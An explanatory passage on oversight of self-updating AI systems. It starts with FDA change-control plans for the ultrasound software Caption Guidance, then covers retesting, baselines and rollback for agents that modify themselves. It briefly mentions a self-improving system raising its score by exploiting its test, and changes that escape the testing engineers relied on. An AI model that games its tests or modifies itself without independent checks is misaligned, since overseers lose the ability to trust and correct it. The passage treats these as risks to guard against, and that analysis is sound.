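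An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. When the FDA authorised it in February 2020, the agency drew attention to the maker's use of such a plan. There is much less public evidence of how well the plans work. The FDA publishes summaries of the devices it authorises, but an update made under a plan needs no new submission and so leaves no comparable public record. Outsiders therefore can't readily tell how many updates makers have released this way, how many candidate versions failed their tests, or whether patients were better off. Publishing this information for each plan would largely show how well the plans work.

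### Systems that update themselves

A predetermined plan assumes people choose when to retrain. Some learning agents could make that choice themselves by turning experience into lasting changes. Pan and colleagues cite work on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which a system identifies its own weaknesses, tests changes, and uses the successful ones to make better changes later. They see three problems: a change the system keeps may damage earlier abilities, a higher score may come from exploiting the test instead of doing the task better, and the system in use is no longer the one engineers tested.

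One proposal is to treat each lasting change a system makes to itself as a repair. The system gets a new version number, someone other than the system retests it, and engineers compare failures before and after the change, using the same process of reporting failures and checking repairs that they use for other faults. A person has to confirm any change with serious consequences. The field record should include what changed, how much the system was used afterward and what effect the change had.

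The proposal is sound in principle, but frequent updates leave little time to collect evidence. An agent that handles 500 tasks a day would need six days to complete the 2,995 failure-free tasks that support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000. If it updated itself every night, it would have changed six times by then. The operator could collect the changes and release them together once a month, or test offline on a large set of unseen cases. Either would help the operator establish how reliable the current version is, but would slow the agent's learning.

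Small losses can also add up. Suppose each update is allowed to break up to 0.5% of the cases that the previous version handled. After 50 updates, each within that limit, the agent could have lost 22% of its original successes (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). Engineers should therefore compare every version with a fixed early baseline as well as with the version just before it. Rollback also gets harder, because engineers may have to remove later changes that depend on the faulty one.

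The line between using such a system and updating it is not obvious. An agent that saves a note about a customer's preferences has changed its future behaviour, but nobody would run 2,995 tests for that. A note that a certain type of refund never needs approval deserves much more scrutiny, even though it may be just as short. The amount of testing should depend on what the change allows the agent to do, and the agent should not decide how much is needed.
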